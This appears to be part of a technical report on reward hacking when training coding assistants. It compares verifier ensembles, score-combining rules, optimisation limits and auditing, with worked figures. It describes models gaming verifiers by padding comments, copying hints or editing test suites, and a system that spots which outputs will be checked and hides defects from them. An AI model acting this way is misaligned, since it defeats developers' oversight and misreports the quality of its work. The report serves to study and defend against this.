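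In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for Campbell's law, $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, $M_A$ is the product of the agent's own goal $G_A$ and the gap $X$ between score and quality. If $X$ averages zero and is unrelated to $G_A$, then $M_A$ does not correlate with $G_A$ over all outputs. But $X$ tends to be positive among the outputs that the developer keeps for their high scores, so a correlation appears there. A developer who looks for a hidden aim in a random sample may therefore find nothing, even though the outputs she uses serve that aim.

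Different models give no protection against a break-in either, because verifiers that run on one compromised computer system fail together.

The measurements in the earlier sections assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking. If 1% of its outputs contain a deliberate defect, 300 reliable random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if the system can tell which outputs someone will check, it can leave the defect out of those, and no number of such checks will find it.

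## What to add where averaging does not help

Suppose a developer finds that her assistant keeps submitting date functions that misread two-digit years, and that every verifier overrates them. Adding more verifiers of the same kind will not fix this. She can add a verifier that uses different information, combine the scores in another way, optimise less hard, check a sample of outputs during training, or retrain the verifiers on the failures she has found.

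### Verifiers with other information

A verifier with information the others lack can help against all four types of failure because it may not share their error. It is especially useful against causal failure, where one trick can raise every existing score.

If ten judges' errors each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.391, as in Kohli's panel, their mean has an error variance of 0.452. Ten more such judges would lower it to 0.421, and infinitely many would lower it to 0.391. The developer could instead add one program that runs each draft on new dates. If its errors also have variance 1 but are uncorrelated with the judges' errors, the plain mean of all eleven has an error variance of 0.382, which is lower than any number of extra judges could achieve.

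Giving the program more than one eleventh of the weight could reduce the error variance further. If the judges' mean has error variance $v$ and the program has error variance $\tau^2$, the best weight for the program is $v/(v+\tau^2)$. Here that is 31%, which lowers the variance to 0.311. If the program makes no errors, the developer can reject every draft that fails it.

For the date function, the program could compare each draft with a parser that another programmer wrote from the specification. The parser takes time to write but almost no compute to run. User complaints are a closer measure of true quality, but they arrive weeks later, after training has continued without them. Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody listed in advance, but they are slow and expensive, and long comments may impress them as much as they impress the judges.

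Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that new sources of data are often the most valuable ones to add. Their novelty alone can delay gaming, but they also fail in less obvious ways. He warns that extra measures help little if the same exploit works on all of them. For example, testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat on tests. A second test suite would add little if the assistant can edit both.

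Manheim also recommends making part of a metric random. But if training picks one of ten judges at random to score each draft, the expected score is still the mean of the ten, so the same drafts maximise it. Drawing new test dates for every draft is more useful, because an assistant cannot copy answers to dates it has never seen.

### Other ways to combine the same scores

Taking the lowest score protects against errors that only some verifiers make. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, each of nine independent verifiers overrated one draft in 10,000 by more than 10 points, and their mean did so for about one draft in 810,000. The lowest score is that wrong only if all nine verifiers are, which would happen once in $10^{36}$ drafts. The median needs five such errors, or about one draft in $10^{18}$. (Real judges are never independent enough for such figures.)

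The median and the lowest score are less accurate than the mean on ordinary drafts. If verifiers' errors are independent and normal with variance 1, the mean of nine scores has an error variance of 0.11, the median 0.17 and the lowest score 0.36, so the lowest of nine is about as accurate as the mean of three. Using the lowest score also lets one harsh verifier veto a good draft.

A developer can instead subtract a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation from the mean. Suppose eight verifiers agree and the ninth overrates the draft by $E$. The mean rises by $E/9$ and the standard deviation by $E\sqrt{8}/9$, so the combined score changes by

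$$\frac{E}{9}\left(1 - k\sqrt{8}\right).$$

If $k$ is above 0.35, fooling one verifier lowers the score. But if the ninth verifier underrates the draft by $E$, the draft loses $E(1+k\sqrt{8})/9$. When $k=1$, this is almost four times the loss under the plain mean. Correct but unusual solutions are likely to lose points this way.

The median suits a panel in which the assistant has compromised some of the verifiers. As long as they are a minority, the median stays between the lowest and highest scores from the others, no matter how high the compromised scores are. However, a minority that is right also has little effect on the median. If the developer adds her date parser to eight judges and takes the median, the parser's verdict will barely change the result.

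In the earlier experiments, Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules prevented a decline that occurred with the mean, whereas Afrin and Shihab found no clear winner. None of the rules corrects an error that all verifiers share. For example, Draft B from the start of this report misreads two-digit years, but its scores of 8, 7 and 9 have a higher mean and a higher minimum than Draft A's scores of 6, 8 and 7.

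| Rule | Draft A (quality 7) | Draft B (quality 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 8 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 7 |
| Mean less one standard deviation | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Median | 7 | 8 |

Draft B wins by 1 point under every rule. If all verifiers overrate a draft by $c$, the mean, the lowest score and the median all rise by $c$ and the standard deviation stays the same, so the shared error raises the draft's score by $c$ under every rule.

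Averaging the reward models' parameters instead of their scores does not avoid this problem either. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same pretrained language model on the same preferences, with different data orders and slightly different settings. They then averaged each parameter across the models and used the resulting model as the verifier.

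Averaging the parameters of several reward models works because models that share their pretraining keep similar parameters. When the differences are small, the averaged model gives roughly the mean of the individual scores, so an error shared by all the models remains, as it does when their scores are averaged directly. The main advantage is that it uses less memory and computation. An ordinary ensemble of ten needs ten times as much of both for every output, while the averaged model needs no more than a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues also report that the averaged model memorises fewer wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble does.

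On summaries of Reddit posts, an assistant trained on the averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging more models delayed the eventual collapse in quality but did not prevent it. The same kind of language-model labeller produced the training preferences and judged the comparisons, so the comparisons could not detect systematic errors in that labeller's preferences. The method also requires the models to share pretraining, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues got their best ensembles by varying it. It cannot combine a judge with a test suite, because a test suite has no parameters to average.

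### Limits on optimisation

A developer can also keep the verifiers unchanged and optimise less strongly. This mainly reduces extremal failure, because it keeps outputs close to those that the verifiers can score accurately.

The usual limit is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what it guarantees when a verifier only accepts or rejects. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the score.) Suppose the verifier accepts a share $p_0$ of the starting model's outputs and the penalty has strength $\beta$. In an idealised version of training, the divergence never exceeds $(1-p_0)/\beta$, and the share of any kind of output changes by at most

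$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.7$ and $\beta = 10$, neither correct drafts nor wrong drafts that the verifier accepts can become more than 12 percentage points more common. The penalty limits how far the assistant moves but does not affect whether it moves towards correct drafts or wrong ones. It also leaves in place any error that was already common in the starting model.

Early stopping ends training before quality falls. To know when to stop, the developer needs a ground-truth check, and a small one may not be enough. If she grades 200 drafts at each of two checkpoints and about 70% are correct, the difference between the two accuracy rates has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so she could easily miss a decline of 5 points.

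Stopping training early does not always help. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple learner that chose among a fixed set of responses. When 10% of the responses the verifier accepted at the start were wrong, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning, so it would have been best not to train at all.

A third limit is quantilisation, which means choosing at random from the top fraction of drafts instead of taking the best one. If the developer picks from the top tenth, no kind of draft can become more than ten times as common as it was among the starting model's drafts.

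Suppose one draft in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score from every verifier. If the developer draws 1,000 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, she has a 63% chance of ending up with a worthless draft. If she instead picks at random from the top 100, which is called quantilisation, the chance is about 1%. But when the errors are harmless, quantilisation loses a lot of quality. With the nine correlated judges from the earlier calculations, a random draft from the top 100 has an average quality of 1.45, compared with 2.68 for the highest-scoring draft. Quantilisation is therefore worth using only where she has reason to fear rare, extreme errors. It does not help if bad drafts are so common that they fill the top tenth.

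Manheim discusses the related idea of rewarding everyone who reaches a set standard and giving nothing extra beyond it. This reduces the pressure to exploit the metric, but limits tend to become targets. Airlines, for example, came to schedule crews as close as possible to the legal maximum duty hours. An assistant that gets full reward for any score above 8 has no reason to improve a draft beyond that, and it may still get there by adding comments.

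### Checking a sample during training

Ground-truth checks can do more than tell a developer when to stop. Moya and colleagues first prove that a method using only the verdicts cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, so ground-truth checks are necessary for that guarantee. If a verifier accepts two kinds of draft, X and Y, training runs the same way whichever is correct. An update that makes Y rarer removes errors if Y is wrong, but removes correct drafts if Y is right. This extends the earlier point that a shared error cannot be detected from scores alone.

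Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers, which means finding out whether each is really correct, and to use the results to correct each training update. It can treat an accepted error of any type, provided the auditors recognise it. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of two prompts, and the verifier accepts or rejects each one.
2. Each accepted answer has the same chance $\rho$ of an audit.
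3. Every wrong answer that an audit finds gets the weight $1/\rho$, and all other answers get zero. At $\rho = 0.25$, each error found counts four times, to stand in for those that the audits missed.
4. From these weights, the algorithm estimates $h$, the direction in which a change of the model's parameters makes accepted errors more common fastest.
5. From the verifier's verdicts, it estimates $g$, the direction that raises acceptance fastest.
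6. It removes from $h$ the part that points along $g$:

$$v = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{|g|^2}\,g.$$

7. It makes the ordinary GRPO update and then takes a second step in the direction opposite to $v$.

A case with two parameters shows what the sixth step does. Let $g = (1, 0)$ and $h = (0.5, 1)$, so that $v = (0, 1)$. A small step against $h$ would lower the share of accepted errors by 1.25 units and raise the share of correct answers by 0.75, so acceptance would fall by 0.5. A small step against $v$ lowers errors by 1 unit and raises correct answers by 1. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an accepted error, holding acceptance constant means that whatever the errors lose, correct answers gain. (This assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.)

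Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Its task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. The verifier looked only at the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so a model could get full reward by copying the hint. The table gives average results on new prompts from five training runs per method:

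| Training | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, auditing every accepted answer | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, auditing half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Correction, auditing a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

GRPO alone almost eliminated correct answers, although the verifier rewarded them as much as copied hints. A simplified case suggests one possible reason. Suppose a model chooses among a correct answer, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and an answer that the verifier rejects. The two accepted answers earn the same reward, and the probability of the more common one grows faster. Copied hints were more common here from the start. Moya and colleagues do not claim that every network behaves this way.

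The version with the fewest audits used 72 per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The sixth step mattered less than the audits. A version without it was behind early in training (65.6% correct after five rounds of full auditing, compared with 85.0% with the step) but finished about level, at 98.4%.

The experiment was an easy case in some respects. All the audit labels were exact, and the prompts invited one particular kind of cheating, so each audit that caught a copied hint was informative about nearly all the other errors. The lowest audit rate tested on the language model was also fairly high, at a quarter. At 1%, each error found would count 100 times, and most rounds of 16 answers would contain no audit. The corrections would still be right on average, but individual ones could easily point the wrong way.

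If the auditors make the same mistake as the verifiers, the correction fails altogether. For example, a programmer who overlooks two-digit years will label the faulty drafts correct. Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the correct answers to some of the training problems, so their method also depends on reliable answers.

### Retraining verifiers on the failures

When checks uncover a failure, the developer can also change the verifiers. She can add two-digit years to the test suite, or have people grade a few faulty drafts and train the judges on the grades. For extremal failure, these additions extend the verifiers' data to the outputs the assistant now produces. For causal failure, she can add padded drafts to the judges' training data, with the same grades as the originals.

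How well this works depends on whether the verifier can represent the pattern in the new data. In the earlier example of comments, the verifiers had learned from 1,000 drafts with at most one comment per ten lines. Suppose the developer adds ten graded drafts of quality 0, each with a comment on every line. For a verifier that fits a quadratic curve, the typical error falls from 3.8 points to 0.03 at $x = 10$, and from 0.9 to 0.03 at $x = 5$, where she added no drafts.

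After retraining, a verifier that can fit only a straight line gets worse on ordinary drafts. Its slope drops from 0.9 to 0.03, so it scores a draft without comments at 0.44 and a draft with one comment per ten lines at 0.47, although their true qualities are 0 and 0.90. The developer should therefore test a retrained verifier on both ordinary drafts and failures she kept out of the training data.

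The main drawback is the ongoing work. Ramé and colleagues point out that collecting and labelling new data as the assistant changes requires people and computation throughout training. The assistant may also move on to an exploit that nobody has found yet. Before they start using a metric, developers can look for some of these exploits by imagining how someone could cheat, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. If the developer trains all ten judges on the same new grades, the judges will share any mistakes in those grades.

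### Whether any rule can replace missing information

A general argument against trying to solve the problem with better rules is that any rule only combines the verifiers' scores, so it cannot add information that the verifiers lack. A system of judges, monitors and penalties may be harder to exploit than a single judge, but it still produces a score, and the drafts that score highest may be far from what the developer wants. The assistant can try millions of drafts against that score, while the developer has only a limited number of human judgements about what good drafts look like, and retraining the verifiers uses up more of them.

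Drafts A and B illustrate this argument, and the proof about X and Y makes it exact. But Moya and colleagues note that their result rules out a guarantee, not success on a particular task, and that knowledge about the task can exclude some of the possibilities. Developers often have such knowledge and do not use it. For example, the specification of the date function may mention two-digit years, but the judges see only the code and the test report. Or a missing file may make a task impossible, so that the assistant can earn a reward only by cheating. The developer could have used a short script to check for the file, and could have let the assistant report the problem and rewarded correct reports.

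A small amount of extra information can also be enough. In the digit task, 72 audits turned a failing run into a successful one. The argument is right about what a new rule can achieve, which is a reason to spend money on information first. It does not show that developers have learned all they can.

### Ten more judges or a thousand checks

Suppose a developer is about to train a coding assistant with ten judges and one test suite. Drafts that fail the suite get no reward, and the judges' mean score ranks the rest. Training will produce 100,000 drafts. If each judgement costs 1 cent, ten more judges would cost $10,000. The same amount would pay a programmer who earns $60 an hour to check 1% of the drafts by hand, at ten minutes per draft.

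With judges like those at the start of this section, going from ten to twenty lowers the error variance of their mean by only 0.03. The quality of the best of 32 drafts would rise from 1.72 to 1.74, and every error the first ten judges share would probably remain.

The 1,000 checks can reveal errors the judges share, though they do not improve any draft directly. Suppose 5% of the drafts that pass the suite misread two-digit years, and all ten judges overrate them. If the programmers check only drafts that passed, they will find about 50 faulty ones, which is plenty to identify the cause. The developer can then add a test for two-digit years to the suite, which runs on every later draft with almost no extra effort. An error that affects only 0.3% of drafts would still have a 95% chance of turning up at least once. Much rarer errors would probably go unnoticed.

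She should spread the checks over all of training, because the assistant changes. If she checks 1% of drafts, a given error will appear in an average of 100 drafts before a check catches it. If she moves half of the checks to the highest-scoring tenth of drafts, an error that occurs only there will be caught after it appears in about 18 drafts. For errors elsewhere, the number rises to 200.

A rate of 1% is far below any that Moya and colleagues tried for correcting a language model's updates, so it would be safer to use these checks to find errors and write new tests than to correct updates. If one error persists, she could concentrate 1,000 checks on a stretch of 4,000 accepted drafts, which gives the one-in-four rate that worked in the digit task.

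Buying more judges would be reasonable if the present ones were very noisy and their errors were nearly independent. If the errors had variance 9 and correlated at 0.02, ten more judges would raise the quality of the best of 32 drafts from 1.44 to 1.63. But the developer can learn the variance and correlation only by comparing the judges' scores with known answers, and Kohli's estimate needed 200 to 300 of them. So she should first spend $3,000 on 300 checks of drafts from the starting model. If the errors correlate at anything like 0.39, she should spend the other $7,000 on checks as well.
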